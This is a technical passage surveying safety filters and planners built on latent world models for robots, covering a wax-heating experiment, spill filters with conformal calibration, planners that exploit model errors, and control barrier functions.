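Suppose a car approaches a wall too fast to stop, and its margin goes from 2 to 1 to −1 whatever the driver does. The final state has value −1. One step earlier, the value is min{1, −1} = −1, and one step before that it is min{2, −1} = −1. A slower car that starts at the same distance also has a margin of 2, but if braking takes it to a state with value 1.5, its value is min{2, 1.5} = 1.5. The value function therefore distinguishes two cars with the same margin, provided the latent state includes their speed.

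Training uses a slightly different version of the equation:

*V*(*z*) = (1 − *γ*)*ℓ*(*z*) + *γ* min{*ℓ*(*z*), max<sub>*a*</sub> *V*(*z*′)}

with *γ* just below 1 (0.9999 in the experiments with the pan). This discount gives the equation a single solution. Without it, a function that assigned every state the same value, lower than any margin, would satisfy the equation too. A reinforcement-learning algorithm learns *V* together with a backup policy that picks the action with the highest value, and it practises only on futures that the world model predicts. In operation, the filter accepts a proposed action if the predicted next state has a value above a small threshold. Otherwise the backup policy takes over.

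The method kept a real robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag or toppling cluttered objects, without any demonstrations of how to recover. A camera can show both hazards.

Others have since developed the method further. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) replaces the abrupt switch to the backup with a smoother correction. With this change, a real robot arm safely completed 80% of its tasks, up from 38%. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) uses such a filter to help a Unitree G1, a walking humanoid robot, avoid obstacles.

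The value function depends entirely on the margin and the predicted latent states, so it can inherit the world model's errors, as Cao and Bansal point out in *When World Models Lie*. It also cannot account for a hazard that the latent state does not represent.

### The pan that stayed on the heat

In the wax experiment, the robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hot plate and must keep the wax from overheating. It can only move the pan up or down. An infrared camera on the arm's wrist records the temperature, and another camera takes ordinary colour images. Kim and colleagues count the wax as overheated once its average brightness in the infrared image exceeds 0.75. Overheated wax has typically melted in part, so the colour images give a clue, but an unreliable one.

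Operators steered the arm through 180 runs, some safe and some unsafe. Kim and colleagues trained their world models on 140 of these and kept 40 for evaluation. The safety labels for every model came from the infrared images, including those for a model that received only colour images as input.

During the test, the robot's task policy held the pan over the hot plate, so the wax would overheat unless the backup policy lifted the pan. The filter that received both colour and infrared images never failed. The colour-only filter lifted the pan in only 3 of 20 trials, a failure rate of 85%. Despite the small sample, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs only from 4% to 39%. A trial also ended when the model's own classifier reported a failure, so the 85% counts pans that the backup did not lift, whether or not they measurably overheated.

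The colour-only filter intervened at an average infrared brightness of 0.587, well below the limit of 0.75, although the timing varied widely. In many trials it intervened early enough, but the backup policy then left the pan where it was.

The world model's predictions explain this better than its alarms do. Kim and colleagues gave each model five steps of history and checked its predictions for the next 16. About a tenth of the true outcomes were unsafe, and both models missed roughly a fifth of those. But the colour-only model also predicted failure for 16% of the safe outcomes, compared with less than half a percent for the model with infrared. In one recorded run, the arm lifted the pan to safety. Both models correctly predicted what the lift would look like, but the colour-only model wrongly predicted that it would end in failure. A backup policy that learns from such predictions gets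 no signal that lifting the pan prevents failure.

Here, the model also raised false alarms about escaping. When a model treats both staying and escaping as failures, its backup policy has little basis for choosing between them. This makes false alarms more worrying than they usually are in a safety check, where they only make the machine more cautious.

This mistake was avoidable even without the temperature. A cool pan and a nearly overheated one may look the same on camera, so, as with the cart and the crate, no filter can judge the action "hold" correctly for both without knowing the temperature. But lifting cools the pan and is safe in both cases, so a backup policy could learn to lift without telling them apart.

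### Avoiding the sight of failure

A simulated version of the experiment shows how hiding a hazard can reverse a backup policy's choice. A small vehicle drives across a plane with a circular hot plate in the middle. It heats up while it is on the plate, cools twice as fast once it is off, and fails if its heat exceeds 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The vehicle looks brighter in the infrared images as it gets hotter, but the colour images show any burn only after it leaves the plate.

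Kim and colleagues trained the models on 4,000 random drives, then placed the vehicle on the plate, cool and at rest. When the backup policy had infrared images, the vehicle accelerated off the plate before overheating, but with colour images alone it stayed there until it burned.

Given what the colour-only model can represent, staying is the better choice. Suppose its classifier returns a margin of 0.5 for any vehicle on the plate, 0.75 for an unburnt vehicle off the plate and −0.75 for a burnt one. Staying then has a value of 0.5 for as long as the vehicle stays. If the model gives a probability *p* that the vehicle will turn out to be burnt, leaving has an expected value of

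0.75(1 − *p*) − 0.75*p* = 0.75 − 1.5*p*

This is lower than 0.5 when *p* exceeds one in six, so the value function favours staying. The policy therefore lets the failure happen while avoiding the images that would reveal it. Remembering how long the vehicle had been on the plate would not have been enough to tell safe states from hazardous ones, because the training drives began at random heat levels.

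More training inside this model would only reinforce the choice. Even while the vehicle burned, the model's predictions could match every later colour image, as long as the vehicle stayed on the plate. Only a measurement from outside the model, such as the infrared image, would reveal the error.

### Measuring how much an observation reveals

Kim and colleagues propose to look for such gaps before deployment, by measuring how much an observation reveals about safety. Let *Y* be the safety label and *X* the observation. The entropy *H*(*Y*) measures how uncertain the label is before anyone looks, and *H*(*Y* | *X*) measures how uncertain it remains afterwards. The difference is the mutual information:

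*I*(*Y*; *X*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

Dividing by *H*(*Y*) gives the share of the uncertainty that the observation resolves, from 0 to 1.

Nobody knows the true *H*(*Y* | *X*) for camera images, so the test replaces it with the prediction error of a simple classifier. Kim and colleagues freeze the network that encodes the images and train a linear probe to predict the label. The probe computes a weighted sum of the network's outputs. They adjust its confidence on separate data and measure its average error as a cross-entropy, which penalizes giving a low probability to the correct label. Cross-entropy is never smaller than the true *H*(*Y* | *X*), so *H*(*Y*) minus the cross-entropy is a lower bound on the mutual information.

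| Experiment | Images | Share of uncertainty resolved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax | Colour | 0.221 | 0.870 |
| Wax | Infrared | 0.801 | 0.969 |
| Wax | Both | 0.853 | 0.979 |
| Simulated vehicle | Colour | 0.182 | 0.864 |
| Simulated vehicle | Infrared | 0.909 | 0.982 |
| Simulated vehicle | Both | 0.903 | 0.981 |

Colour images of the wax give an accuracy of 0.870 but resolve only about a fifth of the uncertainty. Accuracy can be high even when the images resolve little uncertainty, because unsafe moments are rare. In another test on the wax data, about 10% of the samples were unsafe, so a rule that always predicts "safe" would be right about 90% of the time without using the images. The uncertainty would remain at *H*(*Y*) ≈ 0.47 bits.

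The *F*<sub>1</sub> score, which combines precision and recall for a chosen class, has the same weakness. In that other test, the models classified the current state of the wax after five steps of history. With "safe" as the chosen class, the colour-only model scored 0.921, but always answering "safe" would have scored about 0.946. Balanced accuracy is more informative because it gives safe and unsafe examples equal weight. For the simulated vehicle, it was 0.738 with colour images and 0.966 with infrared, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

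A low score in the mutual-information test suggests that the information is missing but does not prove it. The information may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot extract, or it may become available only over several images. The wax scores also come from a small sample, because only four of the 40 held-out runs were left for the final evaluation. The test also needs labels, which for the wax came from the infrared camera. It could therefore show that the colour camera was inadequate only because a better sensor was already there, and it could not have revealed a hazard that nobody had thought to measure.

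### Infrared for training only

The simplest repair is to give the robot the missing sensor, but deploying robots with a full set of sensors at scale may not be feasible, according to the project page for *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*. Kim and colleagues therefore tried using the infrared camera only during training. The encoder receives only colour images, but the model has to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image from its latent state. It can do this well only if the latent state contains an estimate of the temperature, based on whatever the colour images and past actions reveal.

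With this training, the backup policy lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though this result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. A single colour image resolved 0.15 of the uncertainty, slightly less than the 0.221 measured before. The improvement came from better use of history and better prediction of what actions do. The backup policy could learn that raising the pan makes it cooler, without knowing its exact temperature.

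When infrared was used only in training, the timing of the interventions stayed erratic. They were spread over a wide range and mostly came too early, about as they had without any infrared. With infrared as an input, they clustered just below the temperature limit. One would expect safe but poorly timed interventions from a model that represents pans at different temperatures as the same state. Taking the wax off the heat too early keeps it safe but leaves much of it unmelted.

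The safety labels alone had not been enough, even though they came from the same infrared camera and shaped the whole colour-only model. A label contains only one bit for each moment, while an infrared image shows how the temperature changes long before it reaches the limit. In *PIGDreamer*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also give a world model extra information only during training. They align the model's representation with one that has access to this information, and they report that this approach outperforms existing safe reinforcement learning methods.

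Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, tested more directly whether a model should take a sensor's data as input or predict it. In their simulation, a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. They tried to read these properties from the latent state with a linear probe, where a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For stiffness, a model given touch data as input but not trained to predict it scored −0.01, while a model given only images but trained to predict touch scored 0.43.

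An object's stiffness hardly affects how it moves, so a model that predicts only future latent states gains almost nothing from representing it. But stiffness strongly affects the peak force on the finger, so representing it lowers the error of a model that must also predict that force.

Recordings from real robots gave a less encouraging result for sensors used only during training. Tan and colleagues tried to read the current force on the robot's wrist from the latent state. A model that received only images and was trained to predict force scored −0.21. A model that received force but was not trained to predict it scored −0.16, although an untrained network of the same kind scored 0.91. Only the model that both received and predicted force kept it readable, with a score of 0.88. Training a model to predict an absent sensor's readings therefore works only where the remaining sensors contain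 some trace of what that sensor measures. Installing the sensor is not enough either, because the model can lose the sensor's information during training.

A property can also be readable without influencing the model's predictions. In the simulation, extra training targets raised the readability of an object's mass from 0.10 to 0.48, but the error in the predicted effect of a push went from 0.68 to 0.72. This matters for a safety filter because its backup policy depends on the predicted effects of actions. In the wax experiment, the 20 lifted pans are better evidence than any probe that the model had learned the relevant effect.

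### A bottle that may contain rice

The wax illustrates the estimation gap described earlier, and the bottle of rice illustrates the prediction gap, because a spill is easy to see but only once it has happened.

A test for one gap can miss the other. If Kim and colleagues had compared images of the rice with labels from the same moment, the camera would have looked adequate. A test for a prediction gap has to use what the robot observed before acting as *X* and what happened afterwards as *Y*.

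For this experiment they collected 650 trajectories and used a filter without a value function. The robot's task policy proposes a chunk of 16 consecutive actions, about one second of movement. The world model predicts eight frames for that second, and a classifier gives each frame a probability of failure. If all eight probabilities are below a threshold, the robot carries out the first half of the chunk and plans again. Otherwise it stops. One version of the model received only colour images, while the other also received data from a tactile sensor, which could reveal whether the bottle contained rice.

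The colour-only model assigned a failure probability below 0.2 to more than half of the chunks that caused spills. These probabilities may still have been well calibrated. As with the cart and the crate, a model that cannot tell harmful pours from harmless ones can at best predict the overall spill rate among them.

Training with a tactile sensor and then removing it would be unlikely to help with the bottle. Colour images of the wax show some melting and how long the pan has been over the heat, but an opaque bottle looks the same full or empty. Unless the camera recorded someone filling it, the model has no way to estimate its contents.

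### What a calibrated threshold costs

Kim and colleagues instead used conformal calibration to choose the threshold. They set aside 50 runs that had ended in a spill, and took the highest failure probability that the model had predicted for the chunk responsible in each. They wanted the filter to accept at most 12% of harmful chunks. By the rule from the earlier example with 99 hazards, the threshold is the score in position

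*k* = ⌊0.12 × 51⌋ = 6

counting from the lowest. For the colour-only model, the sixth-lowest score was 0.02. In other words, it had put the chance of a spill at 2% or less for at least six of the 50 chunks that caused one. With the tactile sensor, the sixth-lowest score was 0.24.

In the test, the colour-only filter accepted 14% of harmful pours. This is slightly above the target, which can happen with a single calibration set and a limited number of trials. The filter accepted only 18% of harmless pours, whereas the filter with the tactile sensor accepted 60%.

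The colour-only filter therefore barely separated harmful pours from harmless ones. Suppose half of all proposed pours would spill rice. Out of 100 harmful and 100 harmless pours, the filter accepts 14 and 18 respectively, so 44% of the accepted pours are still harmful, compared with 50% before filtering. Accepting 14% of all pours at random would, on average, let through just as many spills and only four fewer harmless pours. If the tactile filter accepted harmful pours at its target rate of 12%, only about 17% of the pours it accepted would be harmful.

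The calibrated filter is safer mainly because it prevents pouring. That may be acceptable for rice, where the backup action is to hold still and an unnecessary stop only wastes time, but holding still would have been the wrong backup action for the pan of wax.

The 12% also applies to each harmful chunk, not to a whole task. The robot plans again after every half-chunk, so it may propose several harmful pours during one task. If the filter's errors were independent, the chance of at least one of five harmful proposals getting through would be 47% (1 − 0.88<sup>5</sup>). The errors are probably far from independent, because the bottle and the view stay the same, but the guarantee is not enough to calculate how much the risk grows with repeated proposals.

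Calibration also requires real failures. Fifty spills of rice are a nuisance to clean up, but a target of 1% would take at least 99 recorded failures, and nobody could responsibly collect those if the hazard were an injury. Exchangeability could also fail, because a heavier bottle or a different grain might change the scores without any visible change in the colour images.

### Hidden causes that nobody has listed

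All of these remedies start from a known hazard. Kim and colleagues knew that temperature and the contents of the bottle mattered, so they chose an infrared camera and a tactile sensor. They say it is still an open question how to supply missing safety information, and that gaps are harder to identify outside controlled experiments. They also offer no formal guarantee for the encoder, dynamics, classifier and backup policy working together.

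*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) describes an approach that does not require a sensor for each hidden cause. A robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, and the result depends on the egg's mass and the amount of oil on the spatula, neither of which the robot observes. The world model predicts a range of possible next states instead of a single one. The filter searches a calibrated set of plausible predictions for the worst outcome and chooses actions that remain safe even then. On a real robot arm, this reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

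The approach uses the fact that, when a cause is hidden, the same action from what looks like the same state sometimes ends differently in the training data. It still doesn't show which case the robot is facing, so the robot has to treat a dry spatula as cautiously as an oily one. If every spatula in the training data was dry, the model can't learn from that data that the egg might slip.

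## Planners that search longer and find worse plans

A planner can make a model's errors worse. It compares thousands of predicted futures and keeps those with the lowest predicted cost. Some are kept because the actions are good, and others because the model underestimates their cost. The planner cannot distinguish the two, so a longer search can find more of both.

An adversarial plan is one that the model predicts will succeed but that fails when the robot executes it. The term comes from image recognition, where an optimizer can arrange coloured blocks until a classifier labels them a tabby cat with 99% confidence. In planning, the planner's own search has the same effect, even without an attacker.

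### A Doom level without fireballs

In an early demonstration, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained an agent entirely inside its own model of a level from the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. An encoder compressed each frame into a latent state of 64 numbers. A second network learned from random play to predict the next latent state and whether the player would die. A small controller then learned to play using only these predictions.

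In some runs, the controller found movements that kept the model's monsters from ever shooting. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made the fireball vanish. The controller also received the prediction network's internal state as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

They could adjust how random the predictions were with a setting called temperature.

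| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the model's monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. The prediction network could represent a future with a fireball in it, but with so little randomness it never switched to that future. Almost any policy therefore earned close to the maximum score in the model, and the resulting policy did no better than random play in the actual game.

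Raising the temperature made the model more random, which brought the fireballs back and made the model harder to exploit. At 1.30, however, the model was so difficult that the controller learned less. The best setting was 1.15, but Ha and Schmidhuber could find it only by testing controllers in the real game, because scores inside the model fell steadily as the temperature rose.

### Success that peaks after 11 rounds

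The Doom controller had a long training run to find its model's weaknesses, but Tian, Wen and Li (2026) show in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* that a planner can find such weaknesses in a single search. They tested world models that other researchers had released, starting with DINO-WM, which predicts the features that a large pretrained vision network extracts from images. In DINO-WM's Wall task, a simulated agent has to go through a door between two rooms to reach the position shown in a goal image.

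A plan has 25 actions in five blocks of five, and the model predicts one latent state per block. As in the earlier example, the planner uses the cross-entropy method with 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds. In each round, it draws the sequences from a normal distribution, then resets the distribution's mean and spread to those of the 30 sequences with the lowest cost. After the last round, it returns the mean as the plan.

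Researchers normally execute only the final plan. Tian and colleagues executed the mean after every round, always from the same starting state, on 148 problems. The success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds and fell to 0.39 after 30. When they extended the search to 60 rounds, it fell to 0.28. The median predicted cost kept falling over the 30 rounds, while the actual cost, computed from the image the simulator reached, rose after round 11.

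They define a planner's adversarial rate as the share of problems that its final plan fails, among those that its plan solved in at least one round. On Wall, the planner solved 122 problems in at least one round, but its final plan failed 64 of them (52%). In all 61 cases where they could compare the two plans, the model predicted a lower cost for the failing plan than for the earlier successful one.

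Tian and colleagues repeated the test on thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used MPPI, a planner that averages its candidates, giving more weight to those with low predicted cost. The adversarial rates ranged from 0% to 68%, with seven combinations at 14% or more and the other six at 8% or less. Whether a long search does harm therefore depends on the model and the task.

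### Why the prediction does not reveal the failure

A monitor could reject adversarial plans if they looked unusual. Tian and colleagues tested several scores for this purpose, measuring each by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failing plan gets a worse score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

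The predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. A novelty score based on the distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example reached 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube. The best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63. These low numbers make sense because the planner has already selected for predicted endings that resemble the goal image, which is an ordinary picture of the task. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans had predicted endings as close to the training data as real frames are.

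The actions themselves were slightly more informative on Wall, where some adversarial plans used larger actions than any in the training data. The share of such actions in a plan reached an AUROC of 0.63.

That suggests clipping every action to the range found in the data. On Wall, clipping raised success from 0.39 to 0.52 and lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 37%. On TwoRoom, a similar navigation task, it removed nearly all the adversarial plans but also lowered success from 0.77 to 0.70. On Cube, it left the adversarial rate at 16%. Only 3% of the actions there were out of range before clipping, and the planner could still combine in-range actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

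### Reading the actions back from the plan

Tian and colleagues propose a repair called the round-trip check, which compares a plan's actions with the states the world model predicts for them. They train a small network *g* on real data to infer the agent's action from two consecutive latent states. Toso and colleagues used a similar network to train a world model, but Tian and colleagues leave the world model unchanged and use the network only to adjust how the planner ranks candidate plans.

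Many different blocks of five actions can connect the same two states, so the network infers only the sum of the five. On TwoRoom, it predicted the sums almost perfectly, whereas a network trained to recover the individual actions did no better than guessing their average. For a plan with *H* blocks, the mismatch is

*r* = (1/*H*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ‖*g*(*ẑ*<sub>*t*</sub>, *ẑ*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) − *s*<sub>*t*</sub>‖²

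where *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is the planned sum for block *t*. The planner then minimizes the predicted cost plus *λr*, with a weight *λ*. Suppose an adversarial plan has a predicted cost of 0.1 and a good plan has 0.3. The penalty reverses their order if *λ* times the difference in mismatch exceeds 0.2. The check therefore does not have to identify adversarial plans reliably, as long as it makes them lose the comparison.

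On Wall, this raised success from 0.39 to 0.76 and lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. It added at most 3.1% to planning time on the tasks Tian and colleagues timed. Stopping the search at its best round would have given a success rate of only 0.56, and penalizing disagreement among several predictors gave 0.61.

| World model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success without check | Success with check |
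|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWM | Reacher | Cross-entropy | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWM | Cube | Cross-entropy | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWM | PushT | Cross-entropy | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
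| LeWM | TwoRoom | Cross-entropy | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | Cross-entropy | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM | PushT | Cross-entropy | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The check raised success in all seven combinations with high adversarial rates. It did not significantly raise success in the other six, and success was lower in five of them, so Tian and colleagues recommend using those planners without the check. Users must execute a planner's plans on about 50 problems to find out whether its adversarial rate is high.

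A fault in the data caused the failures on Wall. In the released images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions record only one. The model learned both and predicted only half the true change in position for each action. Its validation error looked normal, but the planner exploited the fault by choosing actions that were too large. Retraining on corrected positions raised success to 0.82 and lowered the adversarial rate to 5%. The round-trip check recovered most of that gain without anyone needing to know about the fault.

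It would not help with merged states. In the cart example, "drive" takes the latent state from 0 to 1 whether or not a crate of glass lies on the track. The network would correctly infer "drive" from those two states, so the mismatch would be zero even when the cart broke the glass.

### The best of many candidates

Part of this failure is a statistical effect called the optimizer's curse. Suppose a planner compares *N* plans, and the model's prediction errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and spread *σ*. The plan with the lowest predicted cost tends to be one whose cost the model has underestimated. On average, the underestimate is at most

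*σ*√(2 ln *N*)

The proof takes two lines. Let *M* be the largest of the *N* underestimates. For any *t* > 0,

*e*<sup>*t*E[*M*]</sup> ≤ E[*e*<sup>*tM*</sup>] ≤ *N e*<sup>*t*²*σ*²/2</sup>

because the exponential is convex and *e*<sup>*tM*</sup> cannot exceed the sum of the *N* separate exponentials. Taking logarithms gives E[*M*] ≤ (ln *N*)/*t* + *tσ*²/2, and setting *t* = √(2 ln *N*)/*σ* makes the right-hand side as small as possible. The bound is 3.4*σ* for 300 candidates and 4.3*σ* for 9,000.

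Even that slow growth can change which plan the planner picks. Suppose one good plan has a true cost of 0.2, all the bad plans have a true cost of 0.5, and *σ* is 0.1. With 10 bad plans, the lowest predicted cost among them averages about 0.35, and the planner picks the good plan about 90% of the time. With 9,000 bad plans and an equally accurate model, that lowest predicted cost averages about 0.12, and the planner picks the good plan only about 21% of the time.

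*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu et al., 2026) uses the same calculation to explain when more search helps. If the errors are small compared with the real differences between plans, a failure usually means the planner never tried a good plan, so more search can help. If the errors are large, trying more candidates mainly gives the planner more chances to pick a plan because of an error.

They diagnosed failures by computing the model's predicted cost for an action sequence that they knew would work. On PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, this sequence usually had a lower predicted cost than anything the planner had tried. A search four times as large raised DINO-WM's successes from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the planner had always tried a sequence whose predicted cost was equal to or lower than that of the working one. The larger search lowered the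 predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks but the actual cost on only 48, and successes fell from 45 to 43.

On Metaworld, the latent state could represent the difference between success and failure, but the dynamics model predicted the wrong latent states. When Jia and colleagues computed the cost from images of the states the robot actually reached, it separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94. When they computed the same cost from predictions, the AUROC was 0.54.

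In another test, averaging the actions from 30 similar demonstrations, without a model, solved 127 of 168 new tasks. Using a model to choose among the same 30 demonstrations solved 84 or 87, depending on the model.

The formula assumes a fixed set of candidates with independent errors. The cross-entropy method violates this by drawing each batch near the best candidates from the previous one, so it can follow a systematic error, such as the one on Wall, from round to round. Tian and colleagues measured this effect and found that, on average, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their actual costs at round 10, but only 44% did at round 20. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that the usual latent cost does not keep such a search near the actions and states in the training data.

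### A route that reaches only the hazardous states

When a model merges safe and hazardous states, search can make a safety estimate wrong even if the estimate matches the logged data exactly. The following example is invented.

A delivery robot has to drive down a ramp. It can reach the top through a dry corridor or through a wash bay, which is shorter but leaves its wheels wet. The descent is safe with dry wheels, but the robot slides off the edge if they are wet. The encoder keeps only the robot's position, so it maps both situations at the top of the ramp to the same latent state. The log contains 1,000 descents, 950 after the corridor and 50 after the wash bay. A classifier trained on this log correctly assigns a 5% probability of hazard to descents from this latent state.

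Now a planner searches for the shortest route. A brief search may find only the route through the corridor, but a longer one also finds the shorter route through the wash bay, which the planner then chooses. Every descent therefore starts with wet wheels. The model's predicted risk is still 5%, but the true risk is 100%.

For a latent state *z* and a fixed action, the true risk is

*q*(*z*) = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *w*(*x* | *z*) *h*(*x*)

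where *h*(*x*) is 1 if the action is hazardous from physical state *x* and 0 otherwise, and *w*(*x* | *z*) is the share of visits to the fiber that are in state *x*. Training teaches the classifier the shares in the log. The planner's choice of route changes those shares, and on a fiber with merged states this can move the true risk anywhere between 0 and 1. The classifier's output stays the same because its input does. An encoder that also recorded the route would split the fiber and solve the problem.

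Conformal calibration might not help. If descents with wet wheels made up only 1% of the logged hazards, a filter could accept all of them and still meet a 2% limit, even though they are the only hazards on the planner's route.

The shares can also change without a new route. Suppose a human operator recorded the log and could see the wheels, which were dry on 19 of 38 arrivals and wet on the other 19. The operator drove down every time the wheels were dry but only once when they were wet, so 1 of 20 logged descents was hazardous, again 5%. A planner that drives down every time faces a risk of 50%. The logged rate is lower because the operator usually didn't drive down when the wheels were wet, and the encoder discards whether they are wet.

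Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020) describe this problem in general terms in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*. A model that predicts only part of the observation can be confounded by the part it leaves out, because the policy that produced the data used that part to choose its actions. Planning changes the policy by design, and the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that these partial models are not robust when the policy changes.

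### Retraining on the planner's mistakes

One remedy is to execute the planner's plans, record what happens and train the model on the results. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues tested this with DINO-WM in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025). Their planner starts from one action sequence and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that lowers the predicted cost fastest, rather than sampling candidates.

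They measured exploitation by the model-simulator gap, which is the actual distance from the goal minus the predicted distance. In PointMaze, this gap grew during gradient-based planning but stayed near zero with the cross-entropy method. Tian and colleagues likewise found an adversarial rate of 0% for the cross-entropy method on this task. Gradients can lead a planner to model errors that random sampling would miss.

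Retraining on the planner's own trajectories raised success in PointMaze from 68% to 88% but left it unchanged on PushT (76%) and Wall (80%). Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data did not necessarily cause the gap.

Another method worked better. For each logged transition, they looked for the small change to the latent state and action that would most increase the prediction error, then trained the model to predict the logged next state despite that change. This makes the predicted cost vary more smoothly with the actions, so the planner has fewer false minima to settle in. Performance improved on all six simulated tasks, with success rising to 98% on PointMaze, 92% on PushT and 96% on Wall.

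Both methods have drawbacks when there are hazards. Retraining on the planner's trajectories means executing its bad plans, which is acceptable only in a simulator. The adversarial method trains the model to treat nearby states and actions as having the same outcome. This might blur the boundary between safe and hazardous states at places like the edge of a ramp, where a difference of a few centimetres can make the robot fall. Agrawal and colleagues also kept the encoder fixed, so neither method could separate states that the encoder had merged.

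### Failures that come from the scoring rule

Sometimes the model is usable but the planner scores plans at the wrong moment. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (ICML 2026), Vesessook and Yang studied planners that execute only part of an action sequence before replanning. The usual cost measures the distance from the goal at the end of the full sequence, which the robot never reaches under that plan. Measuring the distance at the end of the executed part repaired planning on PushT and TwoRoom. Adding up costs along the way repaired planning on most of a wider set of standard tasks.

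Better timing was not enough when the agent first had to move away from the goal, as in a version of TwoRoom with a distant door. The best planner with a single latent cost succeeded in 26.5% of cases, while planning through intermediate waypoints succeeded in 78.8% to 92.7%. In tasks like this, a failed plan does not show that the encoder discarded something important.

### From missed goals to falls

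Except for the Doom level, these tasks measure missed goals. A failed plan leaves an agent on the wrong side of a wall or a cube in the wrong place, without hurting anyone. An adversarial rate of 52% is therefore not an accident rate, because a robot can miss its goal without causing harm and can also cause harm in reaching it.

The selection effect also applies to predicted risk, because it depends only on choosing plans by a predicted number. A planner that also minimizes predicted risk will favour plans whose risk the model underestimates. On Wall, executing a second plan raised the ordinary planner's success to 0.88, nearly the same as with the round-trip check. Replanning is less likely to work as a remedy for hazards, because a second plan cannot undo an injury caused by the first.

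*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated tasks that come closer to real hazards. An agent can fall through thin ice or a cracked floor, or a robot arm can break on a dangerous patch. Any of these makes the goal unreachable. A typical crossing fails half the time, but the world model predicts only one future. Because training minimizes squared error, that future is the average of crossing safely and falling, which matches neither. Just before an actual fall, a probe classified the predicted latent state as "not fallen".

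When the planner had at least 20 times as many candidates, falls decreased from 22.5% to 12.5% of episodes on the ice, but barely changed on the cracked floor (42.5% to 41.0%) and for one version of the robot arm (32.5% to 30.5%).

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that no amount of search can solve this problem in general. They construct two environments with the same average prediction. In one, the crossing is always safe, and in the other it ends in a fall with probability *p*. A planner that knows only the average must act the same way in both. If an episode lasts *L* steps and a safe crossing takes *T*, the time it loses in the two environments together, compared with the best policy in each, is at least

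⌊*p*(*L* − *T*)/2⌋

For *p* = 0.5, *L* = 50 and *T* = 10, that is 10 steps. The argument resembles the one for merged states, where a safe case and a hazardous case must get the same verdict because their inputs are identical.

The remedy has two main parts. The planner samples eight possible futures for each plan, and it scores them by a learned estimate of the time needed to reach the goal. The estimated time can be short for stepping onto the ice and very long for getting back out of the water. Ordinary latent distance is the same in both directions, so an agent that has fallen in near the goal still gets a good score. Sampling possible falls helped little until the score also treated a fall as permanent. On four of the tasks, average success was 55.4% with neither part, 61.9% with sampled futures alone and 88.9% with both.

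The sampled futures depend on the falls in the training data. Chowdhury and colleagues trained the sampler on 5,000 additional episodes. They used the simulator's record of positions to find the moments near a hazard, which made up half of the training sequences.

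## A cart that leaves its track while its safety certificate holds

A conformal threshold limits errors only for actions that resemble the calibration examples, and a planner that searches long enough can find actions that don't. A certificate gives a stronger guarantee because it proves that a system starting in a certain set of states stays in that set, whatever the planner proposes. Such proofs are easier to find for a latent state than for the full physical state, because the latent state has fewer variables and the work grows quickly with their number. But the proof then applies to the latent state, and someone still has to show that it holds for the physical robot.

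### What a barrier function does

A barrier function *h* gives each state a number, which is zero or positive if the state is safe and negative if it is not. A system that starts safe stays safe if *h* never drops below zero, so it is enough to control how fast *h* falls. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) trace the idea in their survey *Control Barrier Functions* to the mathematician Nagumo, who showed in the 1940s that a system cannot leave the safe set if *h* never decreases at its edge. The modern version sets a condition inside the set as well. In its simplest form, this is

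*ḣ* ≥ −*αh*

where *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes and *α* is a positive constant. Far from the edge, *h* may fall quickly. At the edge, where *h* = 0, it may not fall at all.

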